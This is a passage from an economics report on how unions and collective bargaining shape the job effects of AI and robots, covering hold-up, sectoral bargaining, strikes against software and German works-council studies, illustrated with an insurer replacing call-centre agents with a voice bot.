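The effect of strike bans supports one of the main replies to the hold-up argument, which is that binding contracts can prevent the problem. Grout's result depends on the absence of such contracts. If the union commits to a pay scale before the firm invests and cannot reopen it, the firm keeps the return. The peace clauses in many agreements provide some of this protection, but only until the agreement expires. A three-year agreement protects an AI project that recovers its cost in two years, but offers little protection for one that takes ten.

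Economists disagree about how far employers and workers can commit to terms in advance. Hall describes one school in which the two sides can set terms and keep to them, even when this later causes a separation that both would rather avoid. The other school, which includes Caballero and Hammour, expects them to renegotiate as soon as a new deal would benefit both.

Where contracts fail, repeated dealings may restrain a union, because one that takes the return on one project can expect the firm to cancel the next. But Cardullo and Sulis note that union members cannot sell their stake in the union as shareholders can sell their shares, so they may care less about what happens after they leave. For example, an agent two years from retirement has little to gain from the investments the insurer makes five years from now.

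Industry-wide bargaining is another way to limit hold-up. When an agreement ties pay to the industry's average productivity, a firm that invests more than its rivals keeps most of the gain. This gives supporters of sectoral agreements an argument besides equal costs. But some theorists think the best arrangement links part of pay to each firm's results, because that helps firms with expensive equipment fill vacancies quickly.

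### Bargaining over jobs as well as pay

The substitution argument assumes that the union negotiates pay and the employer then decides how many people to employ. McDonald and Solow (1981), in *Wage Bargaining and Employment*, modelled a union and a firm that settle pay and employment together. Haake, Upmann and Duman (2023) explain in *Wage bargaining and employment revisited* that a deal on pay alone is generally inefficient, because some combination of lower pay and more jobs would leave both sides better off.

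Suppose the insurer pays 260 agents 66 a year each, and a system could replace ten of them for 64 a year each. With no displacement cost, the insurer installs it and saves 20 a year. The union could instead offer a pay cut of 0.1 for every agent to keep the ten jobs. The insurer would save 26 a year, so it would prefer the offer. The agents together would give up 26 a year, but if the ten could earn only 50 elsewhere, the ten would together avoid losing 160 a year.

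The agreement has to guarantee the jobs explicitly, because otherwise the insurer could accept the pay cut, install the system anyway and save another 19. The deal also works only if 250 agents whose own jobs are safe give up some pay to protect the ten at risk. If the agreement requires the employer to dismiss the newest staff first, most of the members voting on the deal know their jobs are safe.

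Employers have their own reason to refuse to bargain over jobs. Dowrick (1985), in *Why Employers Prefer Not to Bargain Over Jobs*, pointed out that fear of job losses restrains pay demands, so a union that has secured the jobs can push harder on pay. Under fairly standard assumptions, an employer that bargains over pay alone gets a larger share of the surplus, and often a higher profit, even though the total surplus is smaller. An employer may turn down talks about an AI project that would benefit both sides because it expects to lose more in the next pay round. American employers can often do so lawfully, since after *First National Maintenance* they need not bargain over some decisions.

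The evidence is mixed on whether unions and firms bargain over jobs as well as pay. *Efficient and Inefficient Employment Outcomes*, a study of Canadian private-sector union contracts from 1978 to 1984, found that bargaining over both fitted the data better than bargaining over pay alone. But *Efficient Wage Bargains Under Uncertain Supply and Demand* noted that union contracts leave employers wide discretion over employment when demand changes. Some agreements fix the number of workers per machine, which McDonald and Solow thought might come close to a full bargain over jobs. *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark, 1990) showed that such rules generally do not. For instance, a rule requiring one agent for every three bots would not stop the insurer from cutting both.

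### Employers that already hold pay down

The substitution argument also assumes that the employer pays the going rate in a competitive labour market. An employer with few local rivals can pay less, and a union there may both raise pay and reduce automation. This reasoning comes from the textbook theory of monopsony, in which one employer dominates hiring.

Suppose the insurer runs the only call centre in town and pays 100 agents 60 each. To attract one more, it must offer 60.1 and pay everyone the same. The extra agent costs 60.1 plus a rise of 0.1 for each of the other 100, or 70.1 in total. The insurer would rather buy a system for 68, even though it pays agents only 60. If a collective agreement sets pay at 66 for everyone, and enough people want the job at that rate, an extra agent costs 66, so the insurer hires the agent instead of buying the system.

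This reply holds only while the AI system costs more than the agreed pay. If the system's price falls to 64, the unionised insurer has a reason to replace all its agents, unless displacement costs outweigh the savings. A non-union insurer would cut some jobs but could still employ many agents at 60 or less. Falling AI prices therefore weaken this reply, as they weaken the protection that severance gives.

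In the model from *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023), non-compete clauses and agreements between firms not to poach each other's staff strengthen employers in pay negotiations by limiting workers' alternatives. But when Jacobo fitted the model to the post-war American economy, greater worker power went with higher unemployment. The monopsony argument is more convincing for a call centre in a small town than for programmers who can work remotely for employers across the country.

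## The case that bargaining reaches too few workers

Some supporters of unions argue that bargaining one firm at a time protects the workers it covers but misses most of those whom AI threatens. If one insurer's agents win good severance terms and a say over its voice bot, for example, agents at other insurers get nothing from that agreement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argued in October 2026 that high union density is sometimes not enough and that sectoral bargaining can help. In its November 2026 brief *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, the Roosevelt Institute asks Congress to clear the way for bargaining over AI across several employers. In Britain, IPPR calls for new legal rights for workers to influence how their employer uses AI in its paper *Strike while AI is hot*.

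The case rests on three claims: unions are rare in much of the work most exposed to AI, automation moves employment out of the industries where unions are strong, and software can keep a business running during a strike. The membership figures are solid, but the evidence on shifting employment comes from studies of industrial robots, and hardly any strikes have tested the claim about software.

Ordinary organising is too slow to close the gap in coverage. American unions represented 463,000 more workers in 2025 than the year before. At that rate, unions would need more than 120 years to cover half of today's workforce.

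### Coverage in the most exposed work

The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) lists legal services, finance and office administration among the sectors most exposed to AI and least unionised. Molly Kinder, Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs of the Brookings Institution call this the "Great Mismatch".

Finance fits the description. Office work fits less well, because unions represent about one in ten office and administrative support workers, a larger share than in the private sector as a whole. That figure includes government workers, who are much more likely to have a union, so the share among clerks at private firms is probably lower.

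Having a union may not be enough to save workers' jobs. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. The union says AI is shrinking the workforce through "passive automation" instead of mass layoffs, presumably because the university doesn't replace people who leave. The union has an interest in blaming AI, but the insurer's hiring freeze would also shrink the workforce without layoffs, and it would leave the union with fewer members.

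The mismatch is much smaller in countries such as Belgium and France, where collective agreements cover nearly everyone, bank staff included.

### Robots and the fall in union density

*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that automation erodes unions. It covers 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018. Comparable membership figures for European regions did not exist, so the researchers estimated them. They used a large survey to work out how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union, given age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region. They then used census data to count the workers of each type in each region. The estimates closely match official records in Norway and Finland. Across the 15 countries, union density fell by an average of 0.38 percentage points a year.

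A region counted as more exposed to robots if, before the robot boom, it had specialised in industries that later adopted many of them. Strong unions might push firms to automate, as opponents of bargaining argue, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers therefore isolated the technology's effect by using worldwide changes in computer prices and chip performance, which no region's unions could influence.

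Agnolin and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in robot exposure cut union density by 34.4% of a standard deviation, or about 0.18 percentage points. That is roughly half the average yearly decline in density. The standard deviation of union density here is only about half a percentage point because it leaves out permanent differences between regions and each country's national trend. A simpler estimate, without the computing data, gives an effect of 0.07 points.

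The decline came mostly from jobs shifting to less unionised industries. For example, a region with 1,000 factory workers, 40% of them unionised, and 1,000 warehouse workers, 10% of them unionised, would have a union density of 25%. If robots moved 100 jobs from the factories to the warehouses, density would fall to 23.5%, even if the rate in each industry stayed the same. In the European data, industries that adopted more robots shrank as a share of employment, and industries that started with more union members later adopted more robots. The new jobs are also harder to organise. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a summary by the same researchers, cites the small firms and high staff turnover in retail, hospitality and personal care.

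Within industries, the researchers found no clear fall in union density. Their main estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. That margin is several times the regional effect, so robots may also have weakened unions inside the factories. An American study, *Unions and robots*, proposes one way this could happen. Robots would make skilled workers more productive, so those workers would give up more by spending time on union activity.

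AI will probably not have the same effect on union density. Robots replaced workers in heavily unionised factories, but if the Great Mismatch is real, AI will mostly replace workers who have no union. A bank clerk who retrains as a teaching assistant moves from an industry where unions represent 1% of workers to an occupation where they represent about 36%. Something similar happened when Chinese imports hit American manufacturing, according to research that Agnolin and colleagues cite. Union membership fell slightly in manufacturing but rose in sectors such as health care and education. If AI mainly threatens non-union work, the prediction that unions will also lose members is weaker. It is more plausible if AI mostly removes jobs like those at Yale.

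### Strikes when software can do the work

A strike puts pressure on an employer only if it costs the employer more than it saves in unpaid wages. The insurer's 400 agents each earn 60 a year (in thousands, as before), or together about 100 a day if they work 240 days a year. If a complete stoppage loses the insurer 300 a day in business, the insurer is 200 a day worse off after saving the wages.

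If the bot can handle 60% of the calls and the losses fall in proportion, the insurer loses 120 a day in business, still saves 100 in wages, and is only 20 a day worse off. The bot therefore cuts the strike's net cost by 90%, and that cost reaches zero once the bot can handle two-thirds of the calls. But the remaining calls may be the more valuable ones. If they account for 80% of the business the insurer would lose without the bot, the strike still costs it 140 a day.

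There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an employer using AI to do a substantial part of strikers' work. The nearest example is older and very small. In early 2024, nearly 16 months into a strike at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, the newspaper published an AI-made illustration and the union filed a grievance, according to Common Dreams' *'AI Will Not Scab Us'*. Common Dreams also reported that management had hired more than two dozen people to replace the strikers, so human strike-breakers did far more than AI to get the paper out.

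Workers have also won terms on AI by striking. In February 2026 a monthlong strike by New York nurses ended in a tentative deal with a 12% raise and AI safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. But software cannot yet turn a patient or change a dressing, so the deal is weak evidence that call centre workers could win similar terms. A strike by people who work entirely on screens would be a better test. About 150 staff at the news organisation ProPublica struck in April 2026, partly over AI, but Poynter (2026) reported that the strike was planned for only 24 hours, which is too short to show whether software could have replaced them.

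The law offers strikers uncertain protection. American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions, and a post on the labour-law blog OnLabor argues that it is unclear whether they may also automate the jobs during the strike. Another OnLabor post notes that the supervisory bodies of the UN's International Labour Organization have not considered the use of AI to break strikes. The post argues that the bodies should treat this practice as a serious violation of freedom of association, since they already object to employers bringing in outside workers indefinitely.

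Unions can also negotiate contract terms that stop employers from using AI to weaken a strike. Video game performers struck for nearly a year before ratifying an agreement in 2025 that lets them suspend consent to the use of their digital replicas during strikes, according to the Roosevelt Institute. Without that right, a studio could keep using a replica of a striking actor's voice. A call-centre union would need a different term, such as a ban on giving the insurer's bot extra work during a strike, because the bot is not a copy of any particular agent.

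Workers' leverage also depends on how easily they could leave for another job. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that tech workers have recently lost much of their leverage, especially because of AI.

### Sectoral bargaining

If one agreement set terms for all insurers, a unionised firm would no longer compete with rivals that owe displaced agents nothing. American law makes such agreements hard to reach. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains that under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, the normal unit for bargaining is a single workplace of a single employer. A union can propose that several employers negotiate together but cannot insist on it.

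In May 2026 New York's hotel association reached an eight-year agreement with a strong union, covering nearly 30,000 workers at 250 hotels. But unions are rare at American banks, so the banks have no obvious reason to make a similar agreement.

States cannot simply require sectoral bargaining in the private sector, because the federal act overrides state law, a rule called preemption. The Roosevelt Institute wants Congress to lift preemption for multiemployer bargaining over AI and related technologies. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) has published a model state law, which describes employer-level bargaining as "ill-positioned" to handle industry-wide challenges such as AI. According to the center's guide, states could use the model law for workers whom the federal act leaves out, or adopt it quickly if the Supreme Court struck down the act.

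Rideshare drivers are among those the act leaves out, because they generally lack employee status. Massachusetts therefore created a system for them, which works as follows:

1. Rideshare companies regularly give the state their drivers' names and contact details.
2. A union that collects signed cards from 5% of drivers gets the list.
3. A union with cards from 25% can ask the state to certify it as the representative of every driver. The companies must then bargain with it.
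4. If talks have not produced a contract after 180 days, the parties can ask for mediation, and 30 days later for binding arbitration.
5. If a majority of voting drivers and the state's labour secretary approve the agreement, it applies to every rideshare company and driver in the state.

The App Drivers Union won certification in May 2026. Block and Sachs (2026), in *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, put the number of workers it represents at 70,000, equal to about 15% of the national increase in represented workers in 2025. The system shows that a state can organise an industry quickly, but it is not yet clear what the workers will gain. The law covers bargaining over wages, benefits, hours and working conditions, and it is unclear whether that includes a switch to driverless cars.

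### Extension to firms that did not sign

European governments often extend collective agreements to firms and workers that weren't part of the negotiations. A union and an employers' association first agree on terms for the association's members. The government then makes those terms binding on the rest of the industry, including firms outside the association and workers outside the union. France does this routinely, which helps explain why a very high share of its workers are covered by collective agreements.

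Extending the agreement would require the insurer's domestic rivals to pay the same severance. It would not bind firms abroad, so it would better protect work that has to stay in the country than calls that an overseas contractor could answer.

American private-sector unions have to persuade each firm outside a contract to sign on. In Chicago, for example, a mechanics' contract with the car dealers' association also covers dealers that chose to accept it through a "me too" agreement.

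### Standards boards

States have more freedom to set standards themselves. A standards board brings together representatives of workers, employers and usually the government to recommend or set minimum terms for an industry. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) says states can create such boards despite preemption. Because the government appoints most members, workers do not normally vote on who represents them or on the resulting terms.

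Minnesota's nursing home board has three state commissioners, three worker representatives and three employer representatives. It must adopt rules every two years. Its first set, in 2024, required higher pay on certain holidays, an hour of training in workers' rights every two years, and a minimum wage of $19 in 2026 and $20.50 in 2027, subject to federal approval. The Economic Policy Institute attributes the board's relative success partly to its dedicated staff and a clear process for turning its decisions into state rules.

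A board for the insurance industry could in principle set a minimum severance payment for every job that an AI system replaces. No American board has done anything close to this. The results the institute lists for recent boards are mostly about pay, overtime and training, and most of these boards can only make recommendations.

### Notice and consultation by law

The law can also give workers a say without a collective agreement. Australia's awards already require employers to consult many workers who have no union, though only after a "definite decision" to make a major change. IPPR proposes requiring British employers to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult, or even negotiate, before introducing it.

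Consultation requires workers to have representatives whom employers can consult. IPPR would add new union bargaining rights and put workers on company boards. For workers these measures don't reach, it proposes a levy-financed fund that each worker could use to buy union membership, training or legal help. The United States would have a further problem, because its ban on employer-supported labour organisations generally rules out works councils.

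### Objections and replies

Employers object above all to the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, complains that sector-specific wage laws raise labour costs for an entire industry. If a sectoral agreement raised yearly pay by more than it raised the yearly cost of displacing workers, it would also give every insurer a reason to automate more. Supporters can avoid this by bargaining harder over severance than over pay, but workers with safe jobs may prefer the pay rise.

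A sectoral agreement that makes displacing workers too expensive has the opposite fault of slowing good projects across the whole sector. If a single unionised insurer forgoes the address system, its rivals still install it and customers can switch to them. Under a sectoral agreement, no insurer installs it. Supporters can reply that slower adoption eases competition among displaced workers, which is a good reason to delay the system by a few years but a poor reason never to install it.

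Uniform terms may also suit large firms better than small ones. A big insurer can afford severance that would ruin a contractor with thin margins. The contractor needs permission to go below the sectoral terms, so the usual answer, that these terms are only a floor, does not help it. Draft legislation from CWA (2026), the communications workers' union, lets employer-level agreements improve on the sectoral terms, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* also stresses that individual worksites could negotiate extra standards. Many German agreements contain clauses that let firms go below the floor with the union's consent, and an American system would probably need them too.

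Some critics think these laws would undermine the existing system. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026), a law review article, argues that sectoral wages and industry councils are eroding the National Labor Relations Act. LRI Online's *The Sectoral Bargaining Movement Is Growing*, which takes the employers' side, describes Harvard's model laws as a way to force sectoral bargaining on one industry at a time, and notes that current and former union officials helped write them. The model law says it is meant to complement employer-level bargaining.

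Enforcement is the objection that supporters take most seriously. The Economic Policy Institute warns that under a sectoral agreement most workers are likely to get the benefits without paying dues or having any organisation at their workplace. A clerk can check an hourly wage against a payslip, but may not know that an ordinary software update has introduced AI. Wage boards can also stop working. California's Fast Food Council lost its chair in June 2025 and had not met again by July 2026, when the institute published its account. OnLabor concludes that wage boards can improve conditions but are no substitute for unions.

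One answer is to pay for enforcement. The Illinois legislature passed a rideshare bill that would give the drivers' union 16 cents from every ride to teach drivers their rights and enforce the contract.

Sectoral bargaining needs a strong union before it can start, and unions are weakest in the industries that most need it. The Economic Policy Institute accepts that large-scale sectoral bargaining probably requires a lot of organising first. Massachusetts made organising easier with its 25% threshold and its lists of drivers, but 25% of bank staff would still be more than 20 times the share now unionised.

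Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, suggests bringing workers to unions another way, by having unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers who lost a job would then come into contact with a union even if their employer had never recognised one. Some countries already have union-run unemployment schemes, which are one reason union membership is higher in some places than in others, according to earlier research cited by Agnolin and colleagues.

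## Job cuts in organised and unorganised workplaces

The best evidence on whether organised workplaces shed fewer workers when they automate comes from German plants that bought their first industrial robots. Existing workers were more likely to stay if their plant had a works council. But plants with works councils did not clearly employ more people overall, because they hired fewer newcomers. Other robot studies have reached different conclusions about how much outsiders lose when unions are strong. Hardly any of this research covers AI.

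### German regions with stronger unions

Economists suspected that worker representation mattered before they had data on individual plants. Robots appear to have reduced demand for labour in the United States and raised it in Germany, where unions are considerably stronger. In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) call this difference a puzzle and argue that unions explain much of it.

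*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth and colleagues, compared German regions. Haapanala and colleagues summarise it as finding that manufacturing workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their original employer in regions with stronger unions. According to Findeisen and colleagues, the job losses from robots occurred mainly in regions with few union members.

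Regions with strong unions differ in other ways, such as the size and age of their firms, and any of these differences might explain the result. A regional comparison also cannot show whether the workers who stayed had any representation at their own plant.

### How the plant study worked

Findeisen and colleagues studied individual plants using an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which included questions about robots in 2019. They used the answers to identify plants that first used robots between 2015 and 2018. They then linked these plants to social security records, which show where people worked and what they earned, even after they left the plant.

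The researchers followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had worked at the plant for at least two years before it introduced robots. This excluded people hired to run the robots. Including them would have made the robots' effect on jobs look better than it was.

The researchers then paired each worker at a robot-buying plant with a similar worker at a plant that had never used robots. The two had to match on sex, industry, broad occupation and whether their plant had a works council. The researchers also took account of pay, experience and plant size. The final sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

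Economists call the method a triple difference. In this invented example, each group starts with 100 workers, and the table shows how many are still at their plant three years later:

| | Plants that bought robots | Plants that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works council | 90 | 86 | +4 |
| No works council | 88 | 88 | 0 |

The researchers measure the change over time by counting who is left after three years. Some people would have left anyway, to retire or take a better job, so the researchers subtract the figure for plants without robots. Robots may also affect retention in plants without a council, so the researchers then subtract the result for those plants from the result for plants with one. The remaining 4 is the extra retention that a council seems to bring when robots arrive.

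Earlier German research found that works councils reduce departures among production workers even in plants that are not automating. That effect cannot explain the figure of 4, because it raises both figures in the top row of the table.

### Who kept their jobs

The real estimate was also about 4 percentage points. This is a large difference, since on average 12% of production workers had left their plant after three years. It amounts to about 15 extra days a year with the original employer. In plants without a council, robots did not make workers more likely to stay.

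Plants that buy robots tend to grow and so have work for more people, which helps explain why robots made some workers more likely to stay. Findeisen and colleagues think works councils steer some of the gains towards job security for existing staff. This fits the councils' legal powers, since they have a say over dismissals but cannot negotiate wages.

The measure counts everyone who left a plant, including people who resigned, not just those who were laid off. Some of them may soon have started at another plant, so the researchers also checked whether people had a job at any firm. Robots reduced the chance of having a job by about 1 percentage point after three years for workers at plants without a council, but had no effect for those at plants with one.

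Older workers accounted for most of this benefit. Councils improved retention about equally for workers above and below 55, but younger workers who left usually found new jobs without much trouble. Without a council, robots reduced older workers' chance of having a job by about 3 percentage points. A council raised their chance of having a job anywhere by about 2 points, a large effect given that only about 2.5% of this group were out of work three years after the robots arrived.

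The researchers also looked separately at people in routine manual jobs, whose tasks robots can most easily take over. Councils improved retention equally for these workers and for other production workers.

### Where workers are easy to replace

Where new workers were hard to find, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their staff. The researchers ranked plants by how many local vacancies and job seekers there were in the occupations each plant employed. Councils made the clearest difference to retention in the quarter of plants that could most easily find new workers. The effect was weaker when the researchers widened this group to half of all plants.

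If workers are hard to replace, a firm faces a displacement cost even when nobody bargains for one. Suppose the imaginary insurer sees a one-in-four chance that its voice bot will fail and that it will have to rehire its agents. If recruiting and training an agent costs 40, each dismissal has an expected cost of 10. If agents are plentiful and a new one costs only 8, the expected cost falls to 2, and the insurer has much less reason to hold back from dismissing them.

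Works councils gave the strongest protection where dismissed workers would have the most trouble finding another job, which strengthens the case for them. A council keeps its legal powers whatever the state of the labour market, whereas the threat of a strike is weakest when an employer can easily replace the strikers. American workers have no equivalent to works councils, so they are likely to have the least protection when jobs are hardest to find.

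### Pay, training and the choice of robots

Councils had no effect on the average pay of workers who stayed. However, they kept pay about 3.5% higher than it would otherwise have been for those in routine manual jobs, whose pay held roughly steady in plants with a council and fell in plants without one. The estimated effect for older workers was also positive but less precise. Councils cannot negotiate wages, but they can influence a worker's pay grade, and so may prevent a demotion when a robot takes over the harder part of a job.

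Plants with councils also trained more of their staff. Before plants adopted robots, the share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher in those with a council than in similar plants without one. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time of adoption, then fell to 7. The increase was about as large for workers in simple tasks as for those in skilled ones. In a typical year before adoption, only 18% of workers in simple tasks had received any training.

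Councils did not seem to deter plants from adopting robots. Plants with councils were about as likely to adopt them as plants without, and had as many per worker. But they bought more of the large, powerful robots that must be fenced off for safety, which made up a share of their robots about 17 percentage points higher than in plants without councils. Value added per worker was about 12% higher in plants with councils than in those without before adoption, and about 30% higher afterward. This fits the idea that councils discourage automation that raises productivity only slightly, because a plant that must also deal with displaced workers needs a larger gain to justify the purchase.

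The evidence on training and productivity is weaker than the evidence on retention. It comes from comparing fewer than 300 plants, with adjustments for size, industry, age and skills, and the researchers call it descriptive. The 12% productivity gap before adoption could easily be chance, so it is unclear how much the gap grew. The jump in training during adoption is clear, but the smaller training gaps before and after adoption are uncertain.

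### How far the result applies

Staff have to set up a works council themselves, and they do so mostly in large plants, so councils are not distributed at random. In 2015, 89% of German workers in plants with more than 500 employees had a council, compared with 9% in plants with 5 to 50. The result held when the researchers allowed large and small plants to follow different trends.

A harder problem is that plants may buy robots for different reasons. If plants with councils bought them to expand and those without bought them to cut costs, robots would appear to affect workers differently even if the councils had done nothing. The researchers therefore controlled for investment in buildings, which often accompanies expansion, and in computers. The estimated effect then built up more gradually and ended up larger but less precise. That is reassuring, though investment in buildings is only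 a rough indication of why managers bought robots.

The margins of error may also be too narrow. The researchers treated each pair of matched workers as independent of the others, but everyone in a plant has the same robots and the same council. The 17,721 workers therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of workers from separate plants would.

Plants that had recently adopted robots also had few of them, an average of 3.5 in 2018, or about one for every 12 workers. The insurer, by contrast, wants to cut 150 of 400 jobs. A council that can find other work for a few displaced welders might not be able to do so for 150 call-centre agents, particularly if the firm isn't growing.

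The German study covers works councils, and unions may have a different effect because they can strike and raise pay. Wages well above the market rate give an employer another reason to automate. The results therefore support the argument that consultation and legal delay protect existing workers, but they provide little evidence on whether higher union pay leads to job losses.

### Fewer new hires

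When plants with councils bought robots, they kept more of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. Around the time of adoption, the plants in the comparison hired an average of about 14 people in the first half of the year, and those with a council hired about 7 fewer than similar plants without one. Before and after that period, the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

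Total employment did not clearly differ between the two groups of plants, but the margin of error was about 10% either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Councils seem to have changed who held the jobs more than how many jobs there were.

That may still be a good outcome, because a 57-year-old who loses a production job may never find another, while a 27-year-old whom the plant does not hire can usually find work elsewhere. If so, the older worker gains more than the younger one loses. Younger workers who left the plants did find new jobs easily, but the study did not track applicants whom the plants never hired.

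Protecting experienced workers by recruiting fewer new ones looks worse if AI makes it harder for young people to start a career, as the payroll data on early-career developers and customer service representatives suggest. An agreement that protected the insurer's experienced agents in this way would then make things harder for the group that already seems to be losing most.

### Insiders and outsiders

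Some political scientists and economists think this pattern is typical of unions. According to insider-outsider theory, a union serves its members, most of whom have permanent jobs. Young jobseekers, temporary staff and contractors have little influence over what it negotiates. When technology reduces the number of jobs, the union protects its members and leaves the outsiders to bear the loss.

This can happen without anyone in the union intending it. Suppose the insurer proposes to cut its 150 jobs over five years by not replacing agents who leave, and promises to dismiss nobody. The 400 agents have good reason to vote for the plan. The people who would have filled those 150 jobs have no vote, and most will never know the jobs existed.

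A competing view, power resources theory, holds that a strong and united labour movement reduces unemployment and inequality for everyone. Unions want this partly on principle and partly because workers can bargain harder when jobs are plentiful. On this view, strong unions should not make robots worse for the young or the less educated.

Haapanala and colleagues expected unions of manual workers to reluctantly accept robots, because outright resistance or high pay claims would encourage employers to automate more. Such a union protects existing jobs, asks for retraining and arranges early retirement. In Finland, for example, workers exposed to automation are more likely to retire early. Early retirement spares them dismissal, but it may also remove a job that a younger person could have taken.

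### Young and less educated workers

To test the two theories, Haapanala and colleagues used labour force surveys from 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. They divided each country's workforce into 18 groups by sex, age and education. For each group, they tracked the share unemployed and the share working in industry (manufacturing, mining and utilities). They then compared changes in these shares with each country's growth in robots and average union density.

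Overall, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in industry's share of the workforce. The rise was smaller in countries with stronger unions. As robots spread in those countries, industry employed a smaller share of young and less educated workers and a larger share of graduates, while the share of older workers it employed changed little.

The gap was widest for people under 35, as insider-outsider theory predicts. Where robots spread fastest, the estimated share of young workers in industry was almost twice as high in countries with weak unions as in countries with strong ones.

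The results for the least educated workers are less negative. In countries with weak unions, the share of these workers employed in industry rose from about 16% to between 18% and 19% as robot growth increased. In countries with strong unions, it fell from 21% to about the same level. The least educated workers in countries with strong unions therefore lost an advantage, but they did not end up worse off than those in countries with weak unions.

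Exclusion from industry did not raise unemployment either. As robots spread, unemployment among the least educated stayed roughly constant in countries with strong unions and fell from a higher starting point in countries with weak ones. The highest rate the researchers estimated for this group under strong unions was about equal to the lowest rate under weak unions. Strong unions did not make robots' effect on unemployment any worse for young people than for others.

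The young people who did not get factory jobs may have found other work or stayed in education. Dauth and colleagues argue that young Germans responded to robots by studying for longer, which could leave society better off overall. Longer study is less certain to help with AI, which can already do much of the work that firms used to give new graduates.

Haapanala and colleagues accept neither theory in full. They think unions seek better outcomes for all groups but cannot restore demand for routine work once technology has reduced it. Their evidence only compares countries, and strongly unionised countries differ from the rest in education, welfare and industry. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, including whether unions help run unemployment insurance, which raises membership, but could not adjust for all of them.

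National union density is also a crude measure of workers' influence. France has few union members, but collective agreements cover nearly all workers. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) uses both bargaining coverage and density to study how unions alter the effects of robots, with data on 24.5 million workers in 15 countries.

Bargaining may also reduce the jobs available to outsiders by raising pay. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, links wider bargaining coverage to better relative pay in occupations that are easy to automate. But it suggests that these gains may increasingly reduce those occupations' share of employment. Workers already in these occupations may benefit while outsiders find fewer openings.

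### Temporary and part-time work

Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, found that automation produced fewer insecure jobs where unions were strong than where they were weak. If unions protected insiders at outsiders' expense, we would expect the opposite. They studied 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018 and counted three kinds of worker: people on temporary contracts who wanted permanent ones, people in part-time jobs who wanted full-time ones, and people who wanted more hours than they had.

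They divided each country's workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education, and estimated each group's exposure to robots from the industries and routine jobs its members worked in. Employers might also buy robots because of local labour problems, such as staff shortages, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. The researchers therefore used robot adoption in the leading country for each industry to estimate how much adoption the technology alone would have caused.

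Groups with more exposure to robots saw a larger rise in insecure work, mostly through temporary contracts. This may be because a firm cannot easily return a robot when orders fall, so it wants workers whose numbers it can adjust. Workers who fear automation are also less able to refuse a temporary contract.

Lewandowski and Szymczak found a smaller effect in groups with more union members, as insider-outsider theory would predict if unions protect the kinds of people who join them. They got a similar result using each country's overall union density, which suggests that the protection also reached other workers. Strict laws on dismissal and temporary contracts had no comparable effect, so unions seem to have protected workers in a way that these laws alone did not.

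The changes were small. Across the 13 countries, the share of workers in these insecure jobs rose by about 2 percentage points from 11%. Technology's estimated contribution ranged from a fall of about 0.5 points in Belgium, Germany and Sweden to a rise of just over 0.6 points in Greece and the Netherlands. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for robots, 1 to 2 points. Either way, automation accounts for only about 4% of the differences between countries.

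These results do not necessarily contradict those of Haapanala and colleagues. Lewandowski and Szymczak measured job quality among people who had jobs, so their figures leave out applicants whom factories never hired. Suppose the insurer needs extra staff while it tests the bot. It might hire 30 temporary agents without a union, but 20 permanent agents with one. The union would have reduced insecure work, but the insurer would have hired ten fewer people.

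A 2023 study by Leibrecht and colleagues, cited by Lewandowski and Szymczak, gives some support to the more favourable view of unions. It linked collective bargaining to a smaller effect of robots on unemployment.

They also examined software and databases, which are closer to AI than robots are. They found no reliable effect on insecure work and no sign that unions made a difference. This might mean that software is less of a threat than robots, but it is a poor guide to the effects of voice bots because the data end in 2018, when hardly any software could hold a conversation with a customer.

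### Hiring by firms that use AI

Fofanah's simulation shows how AI could reduce employment even if nobody lost a job to it directly. When dismissals were too expensive, firms still filled some vacancies with AI systems instead of people.

In the model, AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans, and a firm hires the cheapest applicant who can do the work. A real firm makes the same choice when it buys an AI system instead of filling a post. In each period, an AI system without a position applies to five firms, while a person typically applies to about one.

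When AI cost 70% of the human wage, firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94% of them eventually found work again. Most of the damage came from extra competition for jobs, because dismissed workers had to look for work when many openings were already going to AI systems.

The loss was greatest, at 27.7 of the 300 people's jobs, when AI cost exactly as much as a person. Firms in the model then had no reason to dismiss anyone, and they favoured a human over an AI system that cost the same. But AI systems applied more often and never failed the initial screening, and firms expanded less because AI saved them no money. Unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, and it still rose by 8.5 when Fofanah cut the number of applications per AI system from five to one.

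How much a ban on dismissals helps depends on whether firms can sell more when their costs fall:

| How strongly sales respond to lower prices | Fewer people in work | Loss that remains if firms cannot dismiss anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| Moderately | 12.2 | 5.0 |

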